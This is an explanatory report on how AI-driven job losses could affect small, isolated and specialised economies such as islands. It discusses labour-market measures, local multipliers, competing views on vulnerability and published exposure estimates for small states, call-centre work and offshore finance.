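# AI job losses in small and isolated economies: which places are most vulnerable and which policies have helped

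## How losing one employer or industry affects a small labour market

Artificial intelligence (AI) displaces workers when employers stop needing people for tasks that software can do. The same number of lost jobs may go almost unnoticed in a large city but do lasting harm on an island, in a remote town or in a very small country. Economists have studied such places mainly through older shocks, such as plant closures, shrinking industries and cheap imports that undercut local firms. The concepts they use also apply to AI.

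### The local labour market

A local labour market is the area within which people can change jobs without moving home. Statisticians infer its boundaries from commuting. The UK's Office for National Statistics divides the country into "travel to work areas". In each, at least 75% of working residents must work in the area and at least 75% of its workers must live there, though both figures can be as low as 66.7% in larger areas. There were 228 areas based on the 2011 census. The smallest in Great Britain, around Ullapool in the Scottish Highlands, had 6,800 residents, and London's had 8.4 million. American researchers mostly use commuting zones, which are groups of counties. USDA ERS's *Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas* lists 709 of them for 2000 and explains that county lines often follow politics more closely than the local economy. A small island is usually a single labour market.

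Even a well-drawn labour market area fits some workers better than others. The ONS mapped 153 labour markets across the UK for highly qualified workers and 416 for workers with low qualifications, because less qualified workers commute shorter distances. Neighbours can therefore have very different numbers of employers within reach, and a call-centre operator may have fewer than the official boundary suggests.

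### Small, isolated and specialised

The World Bank, in a piece on its strategy for small states, lists geographic isolation, small populations, reliance on imports and narrow economic bases as constraints that such states face together. Small size, isolation and specialisation are separate properties, however, and each makes losing a job worse in a different way. A small labour market has few workers, so it has few employers and few vacancies at any time. In an isolated one, commuting out or moving away is expensive. A specialised one depends heavily on one industry, so when that industry cuts jobs, many people with the same skills lose their work at the same time. A city of half a million that depends on car plants is specialised without being small or isolated.

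Specialisation is the easiest of these to put a number on. Barreto, Hijzen and colleagues, in an OECD study of structural change in 14 countries, use the Krugman index, which compares a region's mix of industries with the national mix:

Krugman index = ½ × the sum, over all industries, of the absolute difference between the industry's share of regional jobs and its share of national jobs

Suppose one group of industries employs 40% of a region's workers and 20% of workers in the rest of the country. All other industries then employ 60% in the region and 80% elsewhere. The index is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, which means that a fifth of the region's workers would have to change industry for the region to match the rest of the country. The index ranges from zero (no specialisation) to one (complete specialisation). The average region in the study scores about 0.2, and the most specialised reach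 0.5 or more. An island state that forms a single labour market scores zero however narrow its economy, because its industry mix is the national mix. Measuring specialisation there requires looking at the industry shares themselves.

Shetland, an archipelago north of the Scottish mainland with about 23,000 people, is small and isolated but only partly specialised. It had 9,037 full-time-equivalent jobs in 2017, according to *Employment Factsheets 2017* (2018). Aquaculture and fishing brought in nearly 40% of its export earnings, but the Fraser of Allander Institute's *Shetland Economic Accounts 2017* lists schools, construction and retail as the largest employers. Shetland News' *Study finds one in five isles jobs depend on seafood* (2015) reported that the industry's share of jobs was higher in the North Isles, which include Unst, Yell and Whalsay, where its 335 jobs were a third of the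 total.

Small and isolated places can have high employment. Most Scottish island authorities have a higher employment rate (the share of working-age people who have a job) than Scotland as a whole, according to the Scottish Government's *Scottish Islands Data Overview (2025)*. The Fraser of Allander Institute's *Orkney Islands Economic Review* (2020) finds that Orkney has gained from concentrating on a few activities, but that this concentration arguably leaves it less resilient to shocks.

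### Exposure, displacement and persistence

AI exposure is the share of a job's tasks, or of a region's jobs, that AI could do or greatly speed up. Barreto and colleagues report that the share of workers who are highly exposed ranges from about 16% to more than 70% across OECD regions. A worker counts as highly exposed if generative AI could do over half of the tasks in their occupation, whether or not employers will use it that way. Displacement is the loss of a job because the employer no longer needs a person for the work. Exposure does not always lead to displacement. In the same study, regions more exposed to digital innovation gained employment overall, and the losses fell on regions where the exposed industries relied on routine manual work.

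Persistence is how long a place's employment or earnings stay below what they would have been without the shock. Even when a region loses many jobs, the effect can be short-lived if new employers arrive quickly. The region can also recover while the people who lost their jobs do not, since the new jobs may go to school-leavers and newcomers.

To measure exposure, most regional studies use a shift-share formula:

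exposure of a region = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of the region's jobs × the national shock to that industry)

If a region has 10% of its jobs in textiles and 5% in toys, and imports gain 20 percentage points of the national textile market and 10 points of the toy market, the region's exposure is 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.5 points. A region with neither industry scores zero. Researchers then check whether employment fell more in regions with higher scores. *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) traces this method back to the 1970s. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson made the best-known use of it in their study of the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports into the United States in the 1990s and 2000s. Because American imports also depend on American conditions, they built a second score from the growth of Chinese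 imports into other countries to isolate the part of the shock that came from outside the country.

The comparison supports a causal reading if there are many national shocks and they hit industries more or less at random, or if regions with different industries would have followed similar paths without the shock. Borusyak and colleagues warn that with only a few shocks, a researcher has only a few real comparisons, however many regions the data cover. That warning will matter if AI hits mainly a handful of office industries.

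A more basic limit is that the method only compares regions with one another. If employment falls by 5% in exposed regions and by 2% elsewhere, the method attributes the 3-point difference to the shock. It misses the 2% fall, even if the shock caused that too. Economists call this the "missing intercept", and *General Equilibrium Effects in Space* explains that it arises when regions trade with one another, because a shock in one region changes demand in others. The missing effect can be a gain or a loss, since cheaper services might benefit all regions and a nationwide fall in demand for office work might harm them all.

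The formula has two further problems for small places. It applies a national average to every region, but an island may have a single call centre. If the industry halves nationally, that call centre may close entirely or survive untouched, and will rarely shrink by exactly half. Barreto and colleagues also weight each region by its employment, so a city with one million jobs counts a hundred times as much as an island with 10,000. This is sensible for describing the typical worker, but the estimates describe large places far better than small ones. Official data also cover small places poorly. The ONS leaves travel to work areas with fewer than 60,000 residents out of its labour-market comparisons because survey samples there are too small. This excludes 58 of the 218 areas in Great Britain.

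### Tradable jobs and the local multiplier

Tradable jobs, such as call-centre work for a foreign bank, fish processing and tourism, serve customers from outside the area. Hairdressers, bakers and most shop staff serve people nearby, and much of their business depends on the income that tradable jobs bring in. The local multiplier is the number of other local jobs gained or lost for each tradable job gained or lost.

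Bartik and Sotherland (2019), in *Local Job Multipliers in the United States*, describe four forces that shape how an employer's closure affects other local jobs. An employer buys from local suppliers, and its workers spend their wages in local shops. A larger cluster of firms also makes each firm more productive, because specialised workers and ideas are easier to find, an effect economists call agglomeration. The fourth force, congestion, works in the opposite direction, because growth raises rents and wages, which deters other employers. When an employer closes, the first three forces destroy further jobs, while falling rents and wages should in principle draw some employers back.

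Estimates of the multiplier differ widely. Enrico Moretti's influential estimate for American cities, as reported in *A spatial nonparametric analysis of local multipliers* (2013), is about 1.6 extra non-tradable jobs for each new tradable one. His method relates the percentage growth of non-tradable jobs to that of tradable jobs, then converts the result into numbers of jobs. If a city has three non-tradable jobs for each tradable one, and 1% more tradable jobs go with 0.5% more non-tradable ones, each new tradable job brings 1.5 non-tradable jobs. Van Dijk (2017) replicated Moretti's work in *Local employment multipliers in U.S. cities* and found a multiplier of 1.6 to 1.7, with 2.0 to 2.3 for high-wage jobs and no significant effect for low-wage ones. Osman and Kemeny (2022), in *Local job multipliers revisited*, criticised earlier studies for leaving out less populous regions, among other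 things, and estimated a multiplier of only 0.5. What Works Growth's evidence review *Local multipliers* (2019) reports an average of 0.9, but only 0.25 private-sector jobs for each extra public-sector job.

These figures come mostly from places that were gaining jobs, but Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg's *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs* (2017) studied losses. It compared German districts where a large plant had cut at least 500 jobs with districts that had a similar industrial structure and no such layoff. The average layoff removed 1.9% of a district's jobs, and four years later the district had lost 3.7%. About 35% of the decline came from other firms. For each tradable job lost, about 0.4 non-tradable jobs also disappeared, and firms in the same broad industry as the plant were hit harder than shops and services. Wages did not fall, so cheaper labour did not help offset the losses. Two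 earlier studies of smaller layoffs found no spillovers, which Gathmann and colleagues attribute to the size of the shock. However, a layoff too small to disturb a German district could still be a major shock to a small island economy.

Being a small island can both raise and lower the multiplier. It lowers it because much of the money islanders earn leaves the island. Shetland households spent an average of £36,374 in 2017, of which £22,030, or 61%, was spent in Shetland, and imports were equal to 72% of the islands' gross regional product. Some of the money spent locally also leaves, because shops buy stock from the mainland. A simplified textbook example shows the effect. If every pound of island income creates 40p of income for other islanders, who spend in the same way, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or £1.67. If it creates only 25p, the total is £1.33. Closing a call centre that buys its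 software abroad and whose staff shop online therefore destroys fewer neighbouring jobs than it would in a self-sufficient region.

More spending goes to neighbouring places in a smaller area, so losing one job should lead to fewer other local losses, but the evidence for this is weaker than the logic. Bartik and Sotherland estimate a multiplier (total jobs per initial job, including that job) of 1.3 to 1.8 for American local labour markets and 0.9 to 1.2 for counties, which is consistent with the idea. But among commuting zones, the multiplier is no larger in the big ones, presumably because small places also have less congestion. Few American commuting zones resemble an island, and studies of remote economies usually rely on input-output models, which trace purchases between industries. One such study for the Scottish Government estimated that each fish-processing job in Orkney and North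 Highland supported 1.4 to 1.7 jobs in total, counting suppliers. These models ignore changes in prices and wages and tend to overestimate job effects. What Works Growth's *Multipliers from input-output analysis tend to overstate any additional local employment generated* compares an average of 0.73 extra tradable jobs from such a model with 0.4 in its own review of observed effects.

*Local Multipliers, Mobility, and Agglomeration Economies* finds that new tradable jobs create many other local jobs where workers move easily and almost none where they do not. Newcomers bring new spending, and without them a growing employer mostly takes staff from its neighbours. It is less clear whether losing tradable jobs also has little effect on other jobs in isolated places. People who cannot leave after a closure still buy groceries with savings and benefits, which protects local shops, but they also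 still need work.

The other direction is plain arithmetic: one closure is a far larger share of all the jobs on a small island.

### An invented example

Consider two made-up places, an island with 10,000 jobs and a city with one million. Each has 1,500 jobs in call centres that serve foreign companies, and each loses half of them, 750 jobs, to AI. A shift-share measure multiplies the national fall in the industry's jobs, here 50%, by the industry's share of local jobs. That share is 15% on the island and 0.15% in the city, so the exposures are 7.5% and 0.075%. The table adds indirect losses, using the German multiplier of 0.4 and Moretti's 1.6.

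| | Island (10,000 jobs) | City (1,000,000 jobs) |
|---|---|---|
| Call-centre jobs lost | 750 (7.5%) | 750 (0.075%) |
| Further jobs lost at a multiplier of 0.4 | 300 | 300 |
| Total at 0.4 | 1,050 (10.5%) | 1,050 (0.105%) |
| Further jobs lost at a multiplier of 1.6 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Total at 1.6 | 1,950 (19.5%) | 1,950 (0.195%) |

Even if all call-centre wages leaked abroad and the multiplier were zero, the island would lose 7.5% of its jobs, about 38 times the share the city would lose at the higher multiplier. If three-quarters of the island's working-age people had jobs before the closures, and nobody left or found other work, the employment rate would fall to 67% in the milder case and 60% in the harsher one. The lowest rate among Great Britain's larger travel to work areas in 2015–16 was 63.6%, in Hartlepool, a former steel and shipbuilding town in north-east England.

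Recovery times differ just as much. If jobs in both places then grow by 1% a year, the city regains its old total in about ten weeks, even at the higher multiplier. The island takes about 11 years at the lower multiplier and 22 at the higher.

The higher figure is probably too high for most call centres. Van Dijk's result for low-wage jobs suggests a small multiplier, although call-centre pay that is low by American standards may be good pay on a poor island, and losing it would then hurt local shops more. The effect also depends heavily on what replaces the wages. In Scotland's Western Isles, *The economic base of rural areas* (2003) found that income transfers paid directly to households supported 8% of jobs. An island that belongs to a larger country receives more of these transfers when its people lose work, which helps shops and services keep some of their business. An independent island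 state has to fund them from its own budget, just as the closure cuts its tax revenue.

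## Three views of which places are most at risk

The invented island with 10,000 jobs fared so badly because the example assumed that AI could do the work of its call centres, that employers would use it to cut staff, and that the people who lost their jobs would neither move away nor find other work. Researchers disagree about how often real places meet those conditions. Some expect AI to have little effect on remote places for years, since they have little office work. Others think that small, isolated places will lose the most for every job that disappears. Specialists in island economies often reply that such places have always lived with sudden shocks and cope better than outsiders expect. The positions overlap, and the World Bank alone has published arguments for all three.

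### Remote places are sheltered

One view is that small and isolated economies are sheltered from AI job losses, partly because of the kind of work AI does. Robots and earlier software mostly took over routine tasks, many of them manual, and hit factory regions outside the big cities hardest. Generative AI, which produces text, code and images, is strongest at the thinking and writing that make up much of the work in education, finance and information technology. According to the OECD's *Job Creation and Local Economic Development 2024* (2024), the regions that faced little risk from earlier automation are therefore the most exposed now.

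This kind of work is concentrated in cities. The OECD estimates that 32% of workers in urban areas and 21% in rural areas are exposed, meaning generative AI could help them do at least a fifth of their tasks at least 50% faster. Few of the tasks done by fishermen or ferry hands could be sped up that much.

Slow adoption adds to the protection. In the World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, Gabriel Demombynes and colleagues studied jobs in 25 countries. Workers in low-income countries were much less exposed to AI than those in high-income ones, partly because more of them work with their hands or deal with people face to face. Poor access to electricity and the internet lowered exposure further. The researchers expect AI to affect jobs more slowly in such places, which gives governments time to prepare. A ten-year delay would also let many older clerks retire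 before their jobs were automated.

Many remote places are also short of workers. More than four in ten OECD regions saw their working-age population shrink over the past decade, and the OECD sees AI as one way to ease the resulting shortages. For example, if an island council has tried and failed for two years to hire a bookkeeper, using software to keep the books doesn't put anyone out of work.

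These findings are averages. A farming district and a district that answers phones for foreign banks both count as rural, but only the farming district has much protection. The World Bank result is strongest for low-income countries, and few small states are that poor. *The Beak of the Finch* (Baldacchino and Bertram, 2009) lists only four low-income economies among the Commonwealth's small states. The protection also may not last, because the OECD expects exposure to keep growing as developers build generative AI into more software. The OECD also warns that cities' higher exposure could widen existing gaps in income and productivity, because the workers AI might replace are also the ones it might make more productive.

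### Small, isolated places lose most for each job cut

A place with fewer exposed jobs can still suffer more if each lost job does more harm there. If employers everywhere cut the same fraction of exposed jobs, the OECD's shares imply that rural areas would lose about two-thirds as many jobs per 100 workers as cities. Rural areas would still suffer more if each displaced worker there lost a little over one and a half times as much as one in a city. The thin-market argument is that the difference is at least that large.

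One argument for this view is that a displaced worker is unlikely to find a suitable job in a thin labour market, one with few vacancies. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds that the gains from automation tend to arise elsewhere. New technology removes some tasks, but it also lowers costs and creates new tasks, most of which appear in large cities. An insurer that automates a claims office in a remote town may hire people to supervise the software, but probably at headquarters. Rural areas also have weaker digital infrastructure and fewer people with the skills that AI makes more valuable. The paper illustrates its argument with a constructed panel of 120 regions, so it supports the reasoning but does not provide a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

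The harm then spreads through the local multiplier to shops and suppliers that had nothing to do with AI. The China-shock research found that American regions adjusted slowly and incompletely, whereas textbook models predict that people will leave until jobs and workers are back in balance. Holders of this view expect remote places to do no better, because people there have houses that nobody wants to buy after a closure, parents to look after and, on many islands, no larger town within commuting distance. The World Bank also writes that shocks to small states can have "disproportionately large and lasting effects", although its examples are storms, fuel prices and slumps in tourism.

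A place's risk also depends on its workers' capacity to get through job loss. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) measures this adaptive capacity with an index of savings, age, transferable skills and the density of local employment. Most Americans in highly exposed jobs, such as software developers and lawyers, score well, but 6.1 million, largely in clerical jobs, do not. A companion analysis, *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), finds that these jobs' share of employment is highest in smaller metropolitan areas, particularly college towns and state capitals.

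This gives the thin-market argument only limited support, because the index scores occupations. A payroll clerk in Laramie, Wyoming, gets the same score as one in Chicago. College towns and state capitals stand out because they employ many clerks. Only studies of people who lost their jobs can show whether the clerk in Laramie would lose more from a layoff than the one in Chicago.

### Small economies are more adaptable than they look

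Very small countries have not been poorer than others, though we would expect them to be if small size were as damaging as this implies. *Small States, Small Problems* (Easterly and Kraay, 2000) compared 157 countries from 1960 to 1995, including 33 whose populations averaged less than a million, from 42,000 in Saint Kitts and Nevis to 916,000 in Mauritius. Without any adjustment, these small states had the same range of incomes as other countries. After allowing for continent, oil exports and OECD membership, they were about 50% richer per head than other countries, and still nearly 40% richer without Bermuda and the Bahamas. Their life expectancy was about four years higher, and their growth was no slower.

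Small states' growth varied more from year to year, with a standard deviation 1.4 percentage points higher than in larger states. This is partly because their imports and exports were larger relative to GDP, by 54 percentage points, so a change in world prices affects more of the economy. Easterly and Kraay found no sign that the prices themselves moved more for small states, which casts doubt on the usual explanation that specialised exports make their economies unstable. They estimated that openness to trade added about 0.65 percentage points to annual growth, while the extra volatility reduced it by about 0.25 points. They concluded that small states should receive the same policy advice as large ones.

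This is good evidence that smallness does not make countries poor, but much weaker evidence about job losses. Average income over 35 years does not show what happened to people when an industry closed. If the unemployed emigrate, income per head can stay steady while the economy shrinks. Easterly and Kraay had usable data for only 33 of the 55 states and territories with fewer than a million people. They also did not test isolation, because nearly all small states are islands or landlocked, leaving almost none to compare them with. And most of their small states had their own governments, unlike a remote town in a large country.

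The Maltese economist Lino Briguglio, who published an influential index of small states' vulnerability in 1995, later worked with colleagues to explain how countries exposed to shocks can still have high incomes. They distinguish vulnerability, which comes from conditions a country cannot easily change, such as its size and dependence on trade, from resilience, which a country builds in response through its policies and institutions. Singapore has high levels of both, and they call its combination of high vulnerability and high income the "Singapore Paradox". By the same reasoning, AI could affect two islands with the same share of call-centre jobs very differently, depending on their policies and institutions.

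Godfrey Baldacchino, who studies islands, and the economist Geoffrey Bertram doubt that the paradox exists. They point out that vulnerability indices often assume what they are supposed to prove. One United Nations index, for example, includes a small population among its seven indicators. Briguglio advised small states to specialise in export niches, yet a state that did so successfully would look more vulnerable on his own index. Baldacchino and Bertram would rather call vulnerability "exposure to incentives to adapt", and they describe small states as strategically flexible.

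Their criticism weakens the indices more than the distinction, which does not depend on any particular way of scoring countries. They support their alternative, flexibility, by citing the survival of small states, but countries seldom disappear, whatever happens to their workers.

Much of this flexibility happens within households. One account they cite describes a St Lucian with a secure public-service job who also upholstered furniture, was taking a welding course and wanted to learn refrigerator repair. Someone like that loses only part of their income when one employer closes. Families also spread across countries, and relatives abroad send money home. Economists call this way of life MIRAB, for migration, remittances, aid and bureaucracy. Chatbots replacing call-centre workers are little threat to a household that lives on a daughter's wages in Auckland and a father's government salary,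 as long as both incomes continue.

Baldacchino (2006), in *Managing the hinterland beyond*, argues that island jurisdictions, including many that are not independent, use their legal powers to make up for missing land, minerals and customers. Åland, a self-governing archipelago in Finland, controls its own ship register and kept duty-free sales on its ships. Other islands set low taxes to attract foreign companies. Small size helps, because an island with few businesses of its own loses little revenue by cutting their taxes and can gain fees and wages from firms that would not otherwise have come. Half of the 54 places on one list of low-tax jurisdictions were islands or archipelagos. Baldacchino (2014), in *Small Island States*, lists citizenship, postage stamps and internet domains among the other things that small states sell. Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean, has the .ai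 domain.

AI may widen these options. Small places have never been able to employ a full range of specialists, and Demombynes and colleagues suggest that AI could bring medical and teaching expertise to places that lack it. Small states already pool such expertise. Under a World Bank programme, Fiji is becoming a medical hub for Kiribati, Tonga and Tuvalu, which connect to it by telehealth and refer patients there. A nurse on an outer island who can consult a capable AI system may need the hub less often. Companies could also benefit if AI lets a firm of five people take on work that used to need fifty.

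Some of these strategies, however, rely on work that AI can do. Baldacchino and Bertram recommended software and other electronic services to small states because they cost nothing to ship, but AI can now produce such services. Offshore finance is also office work, and Baldacchino notes that a successful finance centre tends to push out farming and small manufacturing, so an island may have few other industries left.

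A place can also count as a success under the adaptability argument when its people may not have done well. St Lucia has replaced its leading industry several times, from sugar to coal in the 1880s, then to bananas and, by 1993, to tourism. Baldacchino and Bertram offer this as evidence of flexibility, but they acknowledge that every change brought unemployment and poverty to the people who lost out. Some of those people went abroad. Supporters of the thin-market view could cite the same history as evidence for their position.

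Recent experience has weakened the argument somewhat. Malifa, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *The State of SIDS Report 2026*, an assessment of small island developing states, credit tourism and offshore finance with decades of success and call remittances a critical buffer, but write that COVID-19 exposed the limits of these models. The islands used to score above other developing countries on a United Nations index of productive capacities, which covers skills, infrastructure and institutions, but they lost that lead after 2010. The editors also expect small islands to get less help from international institutions than they used to. This matters because the islands this literature calls adaptable depend on richer countries to admit their migrants, pay their grants and tolerate their tax laws.

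### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement depends on facts that researchers can check, the most basic being how exposed small and remote places are. If their exposure is low even after counting the industries that bring in outside income, the argument that they are sheltered holds, at least until adoption catches up. If many of them depend on call centres or other office work for foreign clients, average rural exposure is misleading, and the question becomes what happens after the jobs go. High exposure would not refute the adaptability argument, which is about how places respond to a shock, whatever its size.

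A second question is how long losses last. Recovery within a few years would support the view that small economies adapt, while employment that stays low for a decade or more would support the thin-market view. St Lucia's history suggests that researchers have to follow the displaced people as well as the place. If losses last for decades, delaying them by a few years helps only the places that use the time to prepare.

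It is also unclear whether small size itself makes the losses worse, because small labour markets often have older workers, fewer graduates and slower growth, any of which could explain poor outcomes. To find out, researchers need to compare similar people who lost similar jobs in large and small labour markets. Much larger losses in small markets would support the thin-market view, although on the OECD's shares they would have to be more than one and a half times as large to outweigh the countryside's lower exposure. If the losses are similar, Easterly and Kraay's conclusion about countries would extend to local labour markets.

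Emigration is the safety valve that Baldacchino describes if displaced people who move regain their earnings and send money back. The outcome is worse if only the young and well qualified can go, and those who remain lose customers, taxpayers and nurses. This may differ from island to island. By the mid-1980s about half of the people born in the Cook Islands, Niue and Tokelau lived in New Zealand, where they had the right to settle. Islanders without such a right can emigrate only if another country lets them in.

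AI may not affect places in the way earlier shocks did. When a plant closes, one town loses jobs while employers elsewhere go on hiring. Manning and Aguirre note that automation in manufacturing typically worked through such closures, and that the geography of AI may be different. Manning and colleagues add that their index relies mostly on evidence from localised job losses. They say that if AI affects many related occupations at once, the number of jobs available may matter more than workers' own characteristics.

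If AI removes jobs gradually and in scattered places, the older evidence applies, and findings on persistence, size and migration can be used to choose between the thin-market and adaptability views. If AI cuts office work everywhere at once, cities suffer too, and remote places might look sheltered by comparison. But displaced islanders would then have fewer jobs to move to, migrants would have less to send home, and the governments that pay the transfers would collect less tax. This outcome would most weaken the adaptability view, because nearly every way of coping it describes depends on people elsewhere still having jobs.

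## How much of the work in small and remote economies AI could do

Most published estimates of AI exposure are lower for small and remote places than for large cities and rich countries. But these estimates depend heavily on researchers' methods. They also measure the average job in a place, while an island's income may come mainly from one kind of work that AI does well.

### From tasks to places

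For nearly every exposure score, researchers divide an occupation into tasks, such as answering billing questions or typing up minutes, and judge whether AI could do each one or speed it up. They combine these ratings into a score for the occupation, then use employment statistics on how many people work in each occupation to score a region or country.

The OECD's *Beyond automation* (2024) adapts a method that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues developed for the United States. A task counts as exposed if someone using a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could finish it in half the time with no loss of quality. An occupation counts as exposed if more than 20% of its tasks are exposed, and as highly exposed if more than 50% are. A region's score is the percentage of its workers in such occupations.

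These thresholds can make small changes look large. Suppose a town has 1,000 workers: 100 clerks with 60% of their tasks exposed, 300 shop staff with 45%, and 600 builders, carers and fishermen with 5%. Then 40% of workers are exposed and 10% are highly exposed. If new software raises the shop staff's figure from 45% to 55%, the highly exposed share jumps from 10% to 40%, although only another tenth of the shop staff's tasks have become exposed.

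The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, built a different index from nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's official list of occupations. Polish workers rated a sample of the tasks, experts reviewed the ratings, and a model extended them to the rest. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a joint study by the ILO and the World Bank, uses this index and also looks at how much the scores vary within each occupation. Software could take over most of a clerk's job if nearly all the tasks score high, but if some score low, somebody still has to do those. The study therefore sorts exposed occupations into four grades. The lower two lean towards augmentation, where AI helps a worker do more, and the upper two towards automation.

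### The OECD's regional estimates

About 26% of workers in OECD countries were exposed to the AI tools available when Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks, but only 1% were highly exposed. The estimated share of exposed workers was 32% in urban areas and 21% elsewhere, and it ranged from 13% to 48% across individual regions.

The OECD also estimated that building language models into everyday software would raise the exposed share to 70% and the highly exposed share to 39%, even without major advances in the models themselves. A programmer, for example, saves little time by copying code in and out of a chatbot but a lot when the editing program contains the same model. The highly exposed share would range from 16% in Guerrero, Mexico, to 77% in Greater London.

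The similar range that Barreto and colleagues give in the OECD's 2026 *Employment Outlook* comes from the same 2024 estimates. Both publications take ChatGPT 3.5 as their starting point, so their figures don't account for AI agents, which can carry out a long series of steps with little supervision. The method estimates how much faster a person could work with AI, but an agent may not need the person at all. With agents, a claims office on an island might need almost no clerks, rather than just fewer. The estimates are best read as low for office work. They are probably more accurate for cleaning or fishing, because an agent that works through a computer cannot do the physical work.

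Rankings of places by how much of their work AI could do are more reliable than the estimated amounts. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) scored 141 countries with the ILO's occupation ratings, then with two other sets of ratings, including the one by Eloundou and colleagues. The order of the countries hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.99.

Rural areas differ widely around the OECD's average. Excluding Luxembourg and Spain, the share of city workers who could become highly exposed differs by at most 11 percentage points between EU countries. In rural areas the difference is 31 points, from Romania at the bottom to the Netherlands at the top. The OECD's regions are also large, and one can be a whole American state, so a small island is usually counted within the figure for a much bigger area. National figures are more useful for islands that are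 countries.

### Estimates for small states

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Malta's Labor Market* (Gade, 2025), published by the International Monetary Fund, is one of the few close studies of a single small state. Gade used about 10,000 observations from Malta's 2023 labour force survey and gave each occupation two scores. The exposure score measures how far AI overlaps with the abilities the job needs. The complementarity score is high where society is likely to insist on a human. A judge's work, for example, overlaps a good deal with what AI can do, but few people would accept a verdict from a machine.

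About 60% of Maltese workers are in jobs highly exposed to AI. About 30% are in jobs that are highly exposed and in which AI is less likely to complement the worker, which Gade treats as at risk of displacement. These include sales staff, general clerks and business administration professionals. The share at risk is 41% among women and 27% among men, partly because men do more of the physical work in construction and driving. It is 40% among people whose education ended at high school. Workers under 30 and those on lower incomes also face more risk. Gade concludes that Malta is slightly less susceptible to displacement than other advanced economies, and its shortage of workers would cushion any losses.

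The 60% figure shows that Maltese workers lean towards the more exposed half of occupations, not that AI could do 60% of the work in Malta. Gade calls a job highly exposed if it scores above the median occupation, so about half of all occupations qualify by definition. The figure would stay the same if AI became twice as capable at everything, and it cannot be compared with the OECD's 39%.

Gmyrek and colleagues cover 135 countries, including many island states such as Barbados, Fiji, Iceland, Mauritius, Seychelles and Tuvalu, and publish results by income group. About 32% of workers in high-income countries are exposed to AI, compared with about 15% in low-income countries. Most of the gap comes from jobs at risk of automation, since jobs that AI could augment are spread more evenly across income groups.

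The island data behind these averages are thin. The study had individual survey records for about 50 countries, and the only islands among them were the Dominican Republic, Singapore, Sri Lanka and the United Kingdom. For countries without detailed occupation data, the researchers used the country's own count of workers in broad occupational groups but took the scores within each group from a similar country. The score for clerks in Tuvalu, for example, is based on the mix of clerical jobs in a much larger country.

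Murugan and colleagues publish a score for each country. They calculate it like the shift-share measure, multiplying each occupation's share of the country's workers by its exposure score and adding up the results. The occupation scores run from 0 to 1, so a national score of 0.29 does not mean that 29% of jobs are exposed. Luxembourg scores highest, at 0.37, and Burundi lowest, at 0.14.

| Country | Exposure score |
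|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.368 |
| United States | 0.323 |
| Mauritius | 0.289 |
| Barbados | 0.286 |
| Bahamas | 0.282 |
| Jamaica | 0.266 |
| Fiji | 0.259 |
| Philippines | 0.252 |
| Samoa | 0.239 |
| India | 0.217 |

Apart from Singapore, the islands in the table score below the United States, which fits the view that small economies are partly sheltered. Scores also rise with income and with the share of workers in white-collar jobs. That share alone accounts for 91% of the variation between countries. Averages for the whole workforce again don't show the difference between the sexes. In Jamaica, women score 0.317 and men 0.228.

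Regional estimates for the Caribbean and the Pacific are rougher. The World Bank's *Generative AI and Jobs in LAC* finds that 26–38% of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean could be exposed. It estimates that AI could make 8–14% of jobs more productive and fully automate only 2–5%. The World Bank's *Quantifying the Jobs Potential of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) finds that AI could either automate another 13–22% or make them more productive, and that women are twice as likely as men to be at risk of automation. In slides for the Caribbean AI Task Force, Ramlal (2026) reports that more than 40% of women's employment is exposed in the small island states of the Caribbean and the Pacific. He also argues that the exposed jobs are in the industries that Caribbean economies depend on for income.

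### What small economies sell

The size of an economy's service sector is a poor guide to how much of its work AI could do, because exposure varies widely among services. The OECD estimates that almost 97% of workers in finance and insurance in the EU could become highly exposed, compared with fewer than a quarter of those in accommodation. The Caribbean Development Bank's *Caribbean Economic Review and Outlook 2025* classes 16 of the bank's 19 borrowing members as service exporters, which puts beach resorts in Antigua in the same category as fund administrators in the Cayman Islands. In Mauritius, services employ 71.7% of workers, according to Mauritius Trade's *Economic Outline*, but that figure does not separate finance from accommodation.

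Business process outsourcing (BPO), meaning call-centre and back-office work for foreign companies, is probably the most exposed export that small economies have. Agents answer questions about accounts, reset passwords, log complaints and process claims, all in words and through a computer. Murugan and colleagues cite a study of a large call centre where an AI assistant helped agents solve 15% more problems per hour. At that rate, 13% fewer agents could handle the same calls (1 − 1/1.15). The invented island with 1,500 call-centre jobs would lose about 200 of them unless cheaper service brought in more work. The assistant in the study only advised agents, so software that takes the calls itself could remove many more jobs.

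Employers abroad can also cut this work quickly. Gmyrek and colleagues cite research on a large online marketplace where clients in rich countries hire mostly in developing ones. After ChatGPT's launch, the number of outsourced positions fell by an average of 39% and the value of contracts by 48%. Freelance contracts are easier to end than call-centre contracts, so a place like Jamaica would probably lose work more slowly than these figures suggest, although call-centre operators there have already cut jobs.

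Offshore finance is largely document work, such as registering companies, checking clients' identity papers, keeping accounts, and preparing minutes and annual returns. Murugan and colleagues do not score Jersey or the Cayman Islands, so the closest comparison among the 141 countries they cover is Luxembourg, which has the EU's highest share of workers in finance and insurance. Business and administration staff account for 38.7% of Luxembourg's exposure to AI. Malifa and colleagues describe offshore finance as a major source of jobs and public revenue in several small island states.

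If AI replaced the staff who handle company registrations, an island could keep much of its fee income but lose their salaries, along with the income tax and shop spending that come from them. A government that charges a yearly fee for each registered company will collect it whether a person or a program fills in the forms. Clients also come for an island's laws and tax rates, which software cannot supply. The staff are easier to replace, though regulators may insist that a named person remains responsible.

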